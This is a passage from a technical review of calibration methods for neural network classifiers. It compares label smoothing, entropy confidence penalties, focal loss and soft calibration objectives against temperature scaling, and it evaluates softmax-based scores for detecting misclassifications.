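For label smoothing, $\beta = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The second form follows from $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \log K - H(p)$. Pereyra and colleagues also print the label-smoothing term with a minus sign. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister, Salesky and Cotterell, 2020) writes both terms with a plus sign and describes a family of penalties that ranges from one to the other.

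The direction of the KL divergence matters because $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ averages $-\log p_i$ over all classes, so it depends heavily on the smallest probabilities. Changing $p$ from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.9, 0.0999, 0.0001) triples it, from 0.93 to 2.77, while $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$ rises only from 0.70 to 0.77. Label smoothing penalises a probability of zero infinitely, which Meister and colleagues consider a drawback in text generation, where some continuations should be impossible. They recommend the confidence penalty partly because it stays finite. But this advantage is only a matter of degree, because the confidence penalty's optimum still gives every class a probability of at least $e^{-1/\beta - H}$.

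Because log loss is proper, the optimal output under label smoothing is the smoothed true probability, $p_i = (1-\varepsilon)\pi_i + \varepsilon/K$. This moves every probability a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards $1/K$. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) measured the gap between the largest output and the average of the rest in trained networks, and found that with label smoothing the gaps centred on the theoretical value and had fewer extremes.

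### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the labelled class becomes more probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1 - p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 0$ it is the ordinary log loss. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the gradient in the last layer equals the log-loss gradient multiplied by

$$g(p_y) = (1-p_y)^\gamma - \gamma\,p_y(1-p_y)^{\gamma-1}\log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 3$, this factor is 1.29 at $p_y = 0.1$, about 1 at 0.25 and 0.004 at 0.9. The network therefore learns faster from examples it gets badly wrong and almost stops learning from those it already classifies confidently. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the last layer's weights started out larger than with log loss but ended up smaller. If $\gamma$ is 7 or more, the factor is already close to zero at a probability of about 0.5, and training fails. They settled on $\gamma = 5$ when the labelled class has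 a probability below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ otherwise.

They explain the effect on confidence by proving that focal loss is at least as large as the log loss minus $\gamma H(p)$, the penalised loss of Pereyra and colleagues with $\beta = \gamma$. This bound doesn't make the two losses equivalent. For a certain label with two classes and a weight of 3, the penalised loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.63, while focal loss is lowest at 1. Focal loss slows the growth of confidence on the training data but sets no ceiling. (Entropy arguments of this kind remain common, for instance in *Socrates Loss* (2026), which adds an extra "unknown" class.)

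Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss favours the right class but is not strictly proper for any $\gamma > 0$. When the label is uncertain, its optimal output can therefore differ from the true class probabilities. The output is underconfident whenever the top probability is between 0.5 and 1. With many classes it can also be overconfident, which for $\gamma = 3$ happens when the top probability is below about 0.09.

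The next table compares the optimal confidences for two classes. The penalty has $\beta = 0.36$, chosen to match label smoothing on a certain label.

| True probability | Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Confidence penalty, $\beta = 0.36$ | Focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
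| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

One could invert each column to recover the true probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues derive the formula for focal loss, in which the true probabilities are proportional to $p_i/g(p_i)$. The equation for $\pi_i$ above already does this for the confidence penalty. Both corrections assume that training reached the optimum of the expected loss, and a network that has overfitted its training labels has not reached it.

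### Margin-based smoothing

Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, argue that all three methods share a flaw: they push every logit gap towards zero, however small it already is. If this push won completely, every class would get a probability of $1/K$. Their alternative leaves gaps up to a margin $m$ alone and penalises only the excess:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y + \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\ \max_j z_j - z_k - m\big)$$

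They fix $\lambda$ at 0.1 and tune $m$ on validation data. With ten classes and $m = 6$, for example, the logit gaps grow to 6 and stop when the label is certain, which gives a confidence of 0.98. With 1,000 classes, the same margin would cap confidence at 0.29, so $m$ has to grow with the number of classes. When the true probabilities imply logit gaps that are all within the margin, the optimum is the true probabilities. The thresholded penalty shares this advantage, as well as the disadvantage that different inputs can end up tied at the cap.

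The criticism applies more to label smoothing than to the confidence penalty. The label smoothing penalty grows almost linearly with the logit gap, so its gradient stays nearly constant, whereas the entropy term is bounded and its gradient shrinks as the gap grows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained with these methods don't collapse to uniform outputs.

### More than a change of scale

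*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) shows that, for linear classifiers, these methods can change the decision boundary as well as shrink the logits. Temperature scaling after training can only rescale the logits. Without a penalty, training on separable data moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. A convex penalty on the logits gives each example a finite target and training pushes all the logits towards that target, so every example influences the boundary.

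For Gaussian data, the weights learned with a confidence penalty provably point in the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical rule based on the mean and covariance of the data. The direction barely depends on the strength or exact form of the penalty, but the size of the weights depends on both. This would explain how such penalties can improve accuracy, and why their strength often affects accuracy less than it affects confidence.

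Label smoothing satisfies the convexity assumption. Beck and colleagues list the confidence penalty in the same family, but with two classes its negative entropy term, $-H$, is convex only while the logit gap is below about 1.5. Their theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the penalty, though a similar effect is plausible because it also creates a finite target. Their tests used synthetic data and a linear classifier on the features of an image network, so applying the result to a whole network trained from scratch is an extrapolation.

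### What Pereyra and colleagues tested

Pereyra and colleagues introduced the penalty to improve generalisation, and their six benchmarks measure prediction quality. Penn Treebank tests next-word prediction using perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human references, and is the only measure in the table for which higher is better.

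| Benchmark and measure | Baseline | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty | Best $\beta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits, error (%) | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, error (%) | 7.04 | 6.89 | 6.77 | 0.1 |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 2.0 |
| English-German translation, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 | 2.5 |
| TIMIT speech, phoneme error (%) | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 1.0 |
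| Wall Street Journal speech, word error (%) | 14.2 | 11.3 | 12.7 | not given |

The penalty did better than label smoothing on the first three benchmarks and worse on the last three. The improvements in language modelling and speech recognition are substantial. The CIFAR-10 gain was 27 images out of 10,000, about the size of the sampling error, and it disappeared when training included data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images). In translation, the penalty added more than one BLEU point to a model without dropout (randomly switching off units during training) but nothing to the model with dropout in the table. The paper's claim that both methods improve state-of-the-art models across benchmarks is therefore too strong, especially since other models had already reached a perplexity of 66.0 on Penn Treebank.

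The translation result may reflect poor tuning. Pereyra and colleagues tried only three values of $\beta$ (0.5, 2.5 and 4.5). Meister and colleagues searched more finely on three other translation datasets and found that the best values were between 0.28 and 0.95. With those values, the penalty gained 0.5, 1.8 and 2.2 BLEU points over no penalty, nearly the same as well-tuned label smoothing, which gained 0.6, 1.5 and 2.3.

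None of the six experiments measured calibration. Perplexity comes closest, because log loss is a proper score, but the drop from 78.4 to 74.7 could come from lower calibration error, lower refinement error or both. On MNIST, the chosen penalty may have made calibration worse. With ten classes, $\beta = 1$ and a certain label, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.48, but the trained network was right on 98.8% of the test images.

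## Do confidence penalties produce calibrated probabilities?

Label smoothing and focal loss usually bring a network's confidence closer to its accuracy than training on log loss alone. But log loss followed by temperature scaling usually calibrates a network better than either penalty without it. With temperature scaling in every case, networks trained with label smoothing tend to be worse calibrated than those trained on log loss, while the results for focal loss conflict.

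### Label smoothing and focal loss

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Its ECE was 15.0% with log loss, 2.4% with label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and 2.1% with log loss followed by temperature scaling. The corresponding figures were 7.1%, 3.5% and 2.2% for an Inception-v4 network on ImageNet, and 5.6%, 1.9% and 1.8% for an English-to-German translation network. So label smoothing nearly matched temperature scaling on two of the three tasks, and it needed no calibration set. The paper does not tabulate results for the two methods combined.

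Mukhoti and colleagues measured ECE before and after temperature scaling for 11 pairs of dataset and network. The next table gives the results in percent, with the fitted temperature in brackets. Label smoothing uses $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and focal loss uses their schedule with $\gamma$ of 5 or 3. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, 20 Newsgroups contains forum posts sorted by topic, and SST contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

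| Network and dataset | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.52 → 3.42 (2.1) | 7.81 → 4.01 (1.1) | 4.50 → 2.00 (1.1) |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 19.05 → 4.43 (2.3) | 11.02 → 5.89 (1.1) | 8.56 → 4.12 (1.2) |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 15.33 → 2.88 (2.2) | 4.84 → 4.84 (1.0) | 3.03 → 1.64 (1.1) |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 20.98 → 4.27 (2.3) | 12.89 → 7.52 (1.2) | 3.73 → 1.31 (1.1) |
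| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.35 → 1.35 (2.5) | 2.96 → 1.67 (0.9) | 1.55 → 0.95 (1.1) |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.41 → 1.09 (2.8) | 2.09 → 2.09 (1.0) | 1.87 → 1.07 (1.1) |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.23 → 0.92 (2.2) | 4.26 → 1.84 (0.8) | 1.56 → 0.84 (0.9) |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 4.52 → 1.31 (2.4) | 1.88 → 1.82 (0.9) | 1.22 → 1.22 (1.0) |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32 → 5.48 (1.4) | 15.23 → 6.51 (0.7) | 1.76 → 1.76 (1.0) |
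| CNN, 20 Newsgroups | 17.92 → 2.39 (3.4) | 4.79 → 2.54 (1.1) | 6.92 → 2.19 (1.5) |
| Tree-LSTM, SST | 7.37 → 2.62 (1.8) | 4.84 → 4.11 (1.2) | 9.19 → 1.83 (0.7) |

Label smoothing has a lower ECE than log loss in 10 of the 11 rows before temperature scaling, but a higher ECE in all 11 afterwards. Focal loss also has a lower ECE than log loss in 10 rows before temperature scaling, and in all 11 afterwards, although in four of those 11 the difference is at most 0.2 points. Its accuracy is similar to that of log loss, with test errors within two percentage points.

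None of these experiments includes the entropy penalty of Pereyra and colleagues. It may behave like label smoothing, since both give every training example a finite target, though this is an inference by analogy.

### Putting calibration error into the loss

*h-calibration* (2025), which proposes a recalibration method of its own, objects that most training penalties have no direct connection to any measure of miscalibration. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, had tried to supply that connection by adding a calibration error to the loss. The ordinary binned ECE is awkward for gradient descent because a prediction belongs entirely to one bin and then jumps to the next. Their soft-binned ECE instead spreads each confidence $c$ over all the bins, giving bin $j$, with centre $\xi_j$, the weight

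$$w_j(c) = \frac{\exp(-(c - \xi_j)^2/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-(c - \xi_k)^2/\tau)}$$

With 15 bins and $\tau = 0.01$, a confidence at the centre of one bin gives each neighbouring bin 64% as much weight as its own bin. With $\tau = 0.0001$, the neighbours get almost no weight, and the measure is close to the ordinary ECE.

Their other objective, soft AvUC, penalises right answers with high entropy and wrong answers with low entropy, so it also encourages the network to separate right answers from wrong ones.

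If a network memorises its training set, its accuracy and confidence on that set are both close to 100%, which leaves almost no calibration error for either objective to reduce. Karandikar and colleagues handle this case with a modified procedure they call interleaved training.

The experiments trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR, adding the soft objectives to focal loss, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding them to log loss. MMCE is an older differentiable calibration penalty. The table shows ECE before and after temperature scaling. These values use squared gaps and bins of equal size, so they are not comparable with those above.

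| Training loss | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log loss | 9.10 → 5.36 | 5.59 → 1.95 | 3.81 → 2.17 |
| Log loss + MMCE | 4.77 → 4.06 | 1.55 → 1.09 | 3.12 → 2.18 |
| Focal loss | 4.66 → 6.47 | 5.45 → 2.69 | not listed |
| With soft-binned ECE | 2.30 → 5.16 | 1.19 → 2.08 | 3.11 → 1.92 |
| With soft AvUC | 1.57 → 4.15 | 1.58 → 1.34 | 2.26 → 2.02 |

Without recalibration, the soft objectives clearly reduce calibration error. On CIFAR-100, soft AvUC lowers ECE by more than 80% relative to log loss, while accuracy falls from 78.7% to 78.1%. Temperature scaling shrinks its ECE advantage over log loss from 7.5 points to 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and from 1.6 points to 0.15 on ImageNet. The comparison also favours methods with more settings to tune, because the table reports the run with the lowest ECE among those within 1% of the best accuracy.

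Temperature scaling worsened the ECE of all three focal-loss networks on CIFAR-100. It can do this because it minimises log loss, and the temperature that does so need not give the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy for the top class. Karandikar and colleagues fitted the temperature to the soft-binned ECE instead, which gave consistently better results than ordinary temperature scaling but not always better than no scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues picked the temperature with the lowest ECE on validation data, which may also explain why focal loss beat log loss after recalibration in their tests but not here.

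### Better before recalibration, worse after

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that penalties make networks better calibrated but less "calibratable". They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, five times each. They tested label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values). Each cell in the next table gives the ECE before recalibration, after temperature scaling and after histogram binning.

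| Dataset | Log loss | Label smoothing | L1 norm | Focal loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 / 0.68 | 1.84 → 1.35 / 0.70 | 1.85 → 1.22 / 0.73 | 1.01 → 0.80 / 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 / 0.74 | 2.72 → 2.54 / 0.94 | 2.93 → 2.71 / 1.16 | 3.00 → 1.39 / 1.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 / 1.27 | 2.27 → 1.37 / 2.01 | 8.07 → 3.92 / 1.56 | 2.34 → 2.14 / 1.83 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 / 2.52 | 5.85 → 5.22 / 2.67 | 13.31 → 2.71 / 2.61 | 3.82 → 3.77 / 3.16 |

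Log loss is the worst choice on every dataset before recalibration. After temperature scaling it is the best on three of the four, though on CIFAR-100 it effectively ties with label smoothing. After histogram binning it has the lowest average on all four, in several cases by less than the variation between runs.

The experiment was not entirely fair to the penalties, because Wang and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its ECE on the test data before recalibration. Another strength might have done better after recalibration. For focal loss, this criterion led them to choose $\gamma = 5$ on CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups, which lowered accuracy by 4 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Their focal-loss result therefore doesn't refute Mukhoti and colleagues, who used a gentler schedule and lost almost no accuracy.

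The finding on label smoothing is firmer, because Mukhoti and colleagues' own table shows the same reversal. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* also reports it in a newer design, EfficientNet-B4, trained on ImageNet and tested on corrupted images. Before temperature scaling, networks trained with some label smoothing looked best calibrated, but afterwards the network trained without any was best. ResNets behaved similarly.

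### Does the penalty remove information?

Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because a penalised network loses information about which inputs are hard, and recalibration could have used that information. In theory the network needn't lose it, because one can recover the true probabilities from the optimal output under label smoothing.

The loss of information would have to come from training on a finite set. Each training image has one label, so label smoothing gives the same target to a clear photograph of a dog and a blurred one. A network that reaches the target for both assigns them the same confidence. Log loss without smoothing has no finite target, so easy images can end up with larger logit gaps than hard ones.

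Müller and colleagues saw a similar effect in the layer before the logits, where, with label smoothing, training images of the same class formed tight clusters about equally far from the other classes. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) also reports that excessive collapse of this kind harms calibration, although label smoothing gave a lower ECE than log loss on both CIFAR datasets before temperature scaling.

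To test whether information had been lost, Müller and colleagues used distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student's was 0.91%. However, these results reflect the teacher's outputs on training images. On validation images the clusters spread out again and covered the full range of confidences, so the network may still separate hard inputs from easy ones on images it wasn't trained on.

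A lower ECE after recalibration can't settle the question, since even a constant output can have an ECE of zero. In fact, Wang and colleagues' own numbers suggest that lost information explains little of label smoothing's deficit in ECE. Averaged over the four datasets, label smoothing trails log loss by 1.1 points after temperature scaling but only 0.3 after histogram binning. Binning can't restore missing information. It can correct errors that differ along the confidence scale, which a single temperature can't. Their reliability diagrams for CIFAR-10 fit this reading, because the networks with label smoothing remained overconfident at low confidence even after temperature scaling. (Their bins for recalibration and for ECE both divide the scale into 15 equal intervals, which flatters binning for every loss.)

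A better test is to compare refinement error, the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. In Müller and colleagues' translation experiment, the network trained with label smoothing had a higher log loss than the network trained without it at every temperature they tried. This suggests that label smoothing increased refinement error, although a more flexible recalibration map might have narrowed the gap.

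Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*, give an example where label smoothing lowered ECE from 4.80 to 3.93 but cut the AUROC from 90% to 78%. Applying an increasing function to the confidence cannot reverse that drop, so in this example the confidence became less informative about errors. They report that many other training-time methods also made confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above errors.

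Their theoretical argument is weaker. It derives a formula linking ECE to AUROC by replacing the network's accuracy with

$$\pi(1-\pi)(2\,\text{AUROC} - 1) + \tfrac12$$

where $\pi$ is the share of predictions that are correct. But that expression describes how accurately one can sort right answers from wrong ones with a threshold, averaged over thresholds. For the ten predictions from the first section it gives 0.63, while the network's accuracy is 0.70 however its confidences are ordered. The example therefore counts for more than the formula.

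### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

Berta and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that training can focus on refinement error, the part of the loss that recalibration can't fix, because calibration error can be corrected afterward. The usual practice is to keep the network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. That loss includes both kinds of error, which reach their minima at different times. On images, calibration error typically starts rising while refinement error is still falling, so the usual rule stops too early for refinement and too late for calibration.

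One proposal is to fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the model with the lowest validation log loss after temperature scaling. This loss estimates the refinement error, but the estimate is exact only if a single temperature can remove all the miscalibration.

They trained a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet ten times on each of three datasets and applied temperature scaling to every selected network. The table gives test log loss and accuracy for the two stopping rules.

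| Dataset and network | Lowest validation loss | Lowest loss after temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161, 94.6% | 0.154, 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.123, 95.9% | 0.120, 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015, 73.2% | 0.983, 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.798, 78.4% | 0.771, 78.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120, 96.9% | 0.119, 97.0% |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet | 0.109, 97.3% | 0.109, 97.3% |

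Log loss improved by 2% to 4% on CIFAR and negligibly on SVHN. ECE on CIFAR-100 fell from about 2.0% to 1.6%. On tabular data, the new rule helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller ones were noisy, since even one parameter can overfit a small validation set.

Berta and colleagues also solve a simple case exactly, a linear classifier for two Gaussian classes. The direction of its weight vector determines the refinement error, and the vector's length determines how confident the outputs are. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so it can remove all the calibration error without changing the refinement error. Weight decay affects both direction and length, and the amount that gives the best calibration generally differs from the amount that gives the best refinement. Choosing the amount of weight decay by refinement lowered the final log loss by 2%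 in one worked example and by up to 25% in others.

These experiments compare stopping rules, not penalties, so they don't resolve the disagreement over focal loss. They do supply a better way to conduct the comparison. A penalty is worth using if it lowers a proper score after recalibration, and one can choose its strength the same way. (Berta and colleagues switched off label smoothing in one of their tabular networks because it makes the loss improper.)

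### How strong should the penalty be?

For a network used without recalibration, the best penalty strength depends mainly on how much the network has overfitted. Wang and colleagues found the lowest ECE with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on SVHN (95% accuracy), 0.05 on CIFAR-10 (90%), and 0.09, the largest value they tried, on CIFAR-100 (65%) and 20 Newsgroups (73%). When they trained on CIFAR-10 with between 3,000 and 40,000 images, the best strength fell as the training set grew, for all three kinds of penalty.

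For a rough estimate of the smoothing needed, suppose a ten-class network reaches its smoothed target on every training image and is equally confident on test images. Its confidence is then $1 - 0.9\varepsilon$, so matching 95% accuracy would take $\varepsilon = 0.056$. The best value on SVHN was much smaller because networks are usually less confident on new images than on training images. In either case, the penalty has to offset the gap between training and test accuracy, which shrinks with more data.

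Label smoothing can make a network underconfident even when some training labels are wrong. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) repeats the common view that smoothing is useful in that case. Suppose a tenth of the labels are replaced at random with one of ten classes, and the network learns the resulting frequencies without memorising individual labels. For an image that clearly belongs to one class, training with log loss gives a confidence of 0.91, which is calibrated for test labels with the same noise. Adding label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers the confidence to 0.83, which is 8 percentage points too low for noisy test labels and 17 too low for clean ones.

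If the network memorises the wrong labels instead, it needs some correction, and temperature scaling may not be enough. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) added label noise to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and compared ordinary training with Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels. Mixup gave better calibration than ordinary training, even when temperature scaling was applied after ordinary training. This is the clearest case here for changing the training, although the comparison does not show whether a more flexible recalibration map would have matched Mixup.

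A penalty of fixed strength can easily make a network underconfident. On Tiny-ImageNet, the log-loss network in Mukhoti and colleagues' table has an ECE of 15.3% and an optimal temperature of 1.4, which indicates overconfidence. With label smoothing the ECE is almost identical, but the temperature is 0.7, which indicates underconfidence. On SST, focal loss with $\gamma$ fixed at 3 raised the ECE from 7.4% to 16.1%, with a temperature of 0.5. SST has only two classes, and in that case the optimal outputs of focal loss are strongly underconfident when labels are uncertain. Some recent image networks are slightly underconfident even without a penalty, and any fixed strength worsens their calibration.

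## How can the spread of the softmax output reveal errors?

A network is more likely to be wrong when it divides its probability among several classes than when it puts nearly all of it on one. A wide spread, or dispersion, can therefore signal a likely error. The dispersion score need not be a probability, because it only has to rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

### Four measures of dispersion

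With $p_{(2)}$ for the second-largest probability, four measures are common:

- one minus the confidence, $1 - \hat p$
- normalised entropy, $-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_k p_k \log p_k$
- the gap measure, $1 - (\hat p - p_{(2)})$
- the Gini index, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the distribution differ

All four measures are zero when one class has all the probability. Normalised entropy reaches 1 only when all classes are equally likely, whereas the gap measure reaches 1 whenever two classes tie for the highest probability.

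With two classes, each measure is a decreasing function of the confidence, so all four rank predictions identically. With more classes they can disagree, as these two outputs over six classes show:

| Output | 1 − confidence | Normalised entropy | Gap measure | Gini index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

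The two outputs have the same confidence. The second is more uncertain by entropy and the Gini index, because its probability is spread over more classes, but the first is more uncertain by the gap measure, because its two highest probabilities are closer together.

If the softmax probabilities are the true ones, a prediction with confidence 0.5 is wrong half the time, whatever the rest of the vector contains. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, cite a classical result called Chow's rule, which states that no score is then better than confidence for deciding which predictions to reject. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) derives a similar result from the theory of likelihood-ratio tests. It also shows that a score based on the raw logits is optimal if the probabilities are correct and the two leading classes hold nearly all the probability.

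The other measures can therefore help only when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the network is overconfident and a temperature of 2 would correct it. The true chances of being right are then 43% for the first output and 31% for the second, so entropy and the Gini index rank the two outputs correctly. If the network is instead underconfident and needs a temperature of 0.5, the chances are 60% and 83%, and the gap measure ranks them correctly. So the best measure depends on how the network is miscalibrated.

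### Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline

The usual baseline for error detection is confidence itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* by testing how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in several fields. The table gives some of their results in percent. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the target, and for a random detector it would roughly equal the error rate.

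| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Average precision | Mean confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | 1.7 | 97 | 48 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 5.0 | 93 | 43 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 20.7 | 87 | 62 | 66 |
| IMDb film reviews | 11.9 | 82 | 36 | 74 |
| Part-of-speech tags, news | 3.7 | 96 | 51 | 71 |
| Part-of-speech tags, tweets | 12.6 | 89 | 53 | 69 |

The digit classifier's wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%, but its right answers usually had higher confidence, so ranking answers by confidence separated the right ones from the wrong ones very well.

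An error detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. On CIFAR-10, right answers outnumber wrong ones by about 19 to 1, so flagging even a small share of the right answers can produce more false alarms than real errors. A detector with an AUROC of 93% there has an average precision of only 43%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the output and the uniform distribution, and found results that closely tracked those for confidence. Ranking by this divergence is equivalent to ranking by entropy.

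### Is any other measure better for image classifiers?

In recent tests on image classifiers, confidence is still the best single measure of softmax dispersion or within about half a percentage point of the best. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared it with other scores on four datasets, each with four to ten classes. They used networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer for each dataset.

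| Networks | Confidence | Logit margin | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional networks (48 runs) | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.870 |
| Vision transformers (36 runs) | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.878 |

The values are AUROCs on ordinary test data. The logit margin is the difference between the two largest logits, which equals $\log(\hat p / p_{(2)})$. It compares the two largest probabilities by their ratio, while the gap measure uses their difference. For the convolutional networks, entropy beat confidence on only one dataset, a set of retinal scans, by 0.782 to 0.778.

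Applying temperature scaling first left the AUROC of confidence almost unchanged. Temperature can change the ranking, as the six-class example shows, but most of these networks already had a low calibration error.

With ten classes, the choice between confidence and entropy hardly matters. *ShiftGuard* (2026) found that their rank correlation on its test set rounded to 1.000. With many classes, entropy can rank a confident answer as more doubtful than an uncertain one, because the contributions of many tiny probabilities add up. If a network gives one class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 999 others, the entropy is 1.02. If it splits the probability between two classes at 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is only 0.67.

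This may partly explain the results in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), which tested networks with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 77 sets of corrupted or otherwise unusual images, so they provide little evidence about ordinary photographs. GEN is a generalised form of entropy.

| Network | Confidence | Gini index | GEN | Largest logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
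| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.851 | 0.799 | 0.802 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.852 | 0.815 | 0.808 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.829 | 0.803 | 0.785 |

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) argue for the Gini index in *DOCTOR*, on the grounds that confidence discards useful information because it uses only one probability. They also prove that, when the softmax probabilities are correct, the chance of error lies between $1 - \sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}$ and $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. For the two six-class outputs, these ranges are 0.35 to 0.58 and 0.45 to 0.70, and both contain the true value of 0.5.

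In their tests on four image datasets, the AUROC of the Gini index was at most 0.2 points higher than that of confidence. They report a larger gain on IMDb reviews, from 83.7% to 84.4%. But these reviews have only two classes, so the two scores must rank them identically. The difference has to come from the evaluation, perhaps from the grid of thresholds used to trace the curves. In the same table, another of their scores has an AUROC of 68.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.8% for confidence. These values should also be equal, because that score is a strictly monotone function of confidence.

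Granese and colleagues obtained a clearer gain, of about one point, by altering each image slightly before computing the score. This requires access to the network's gradients. They also chose the size of the alteration by its results on the test data, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new data.

### When confidence ranks badly

Cattelan and Silva studied 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and found several that were accurate but whose confidence scores were very poor at separating correct predictions from errors. The worst was an EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose error rate never fell below 5%, however few images it answered. At low coverage, its error rate even rose as it answered fewer images.

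Their remedy starts from the logits. They subtract the mean logit $\mu$, divide by a norm, and use the largest result as the score:

$$\max_k \frac{z_k - \mu}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

They choose $p$ on a small labelled set, with one image per class or fewer. The score measures how far the top logit stands out from the others, regardless of their overall scale. With $p = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 score 0.71, and so do 6, 3 and 0, although their softmax confidence is much higher. Removing the scale helps if it varies between images for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right.

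With the new score, the EfficientNet reached a 2% error rate while answering 55% of the images. Across the 84 networks, how well a network could select its answers with this score depended almost entirely on its accuracy. Neither of the 2026 comparisons above includes the score, so they don't show whether confidence would still perform better. Anyone using a large pretrained classifier should probably test both confidence and the new score.

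### Scores that use more than one output

Another approach is to check whether a prediction is stable under small changes to the image. Kalita and Singh slightly rotated, blurred and brightened each image, among other changes, and combined how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much the confidence moved into one score. For the convolutional networks, this score had an AUROC of 0.819, well below the 0.876 for confidence, and it required seven passes through the network.

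They also explain why. If a change moves the logits by a vector $\Delta$, the predicted class can flip only when the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$. The original output already contains this margin, so the changes can add information only if they move the logits of wrong predictions further than those of right ones with the same margin. In the experiments, the size of the movement barely predicted errors among images with similar margins, with an AUROC of 0.515 (chance is 0.5).

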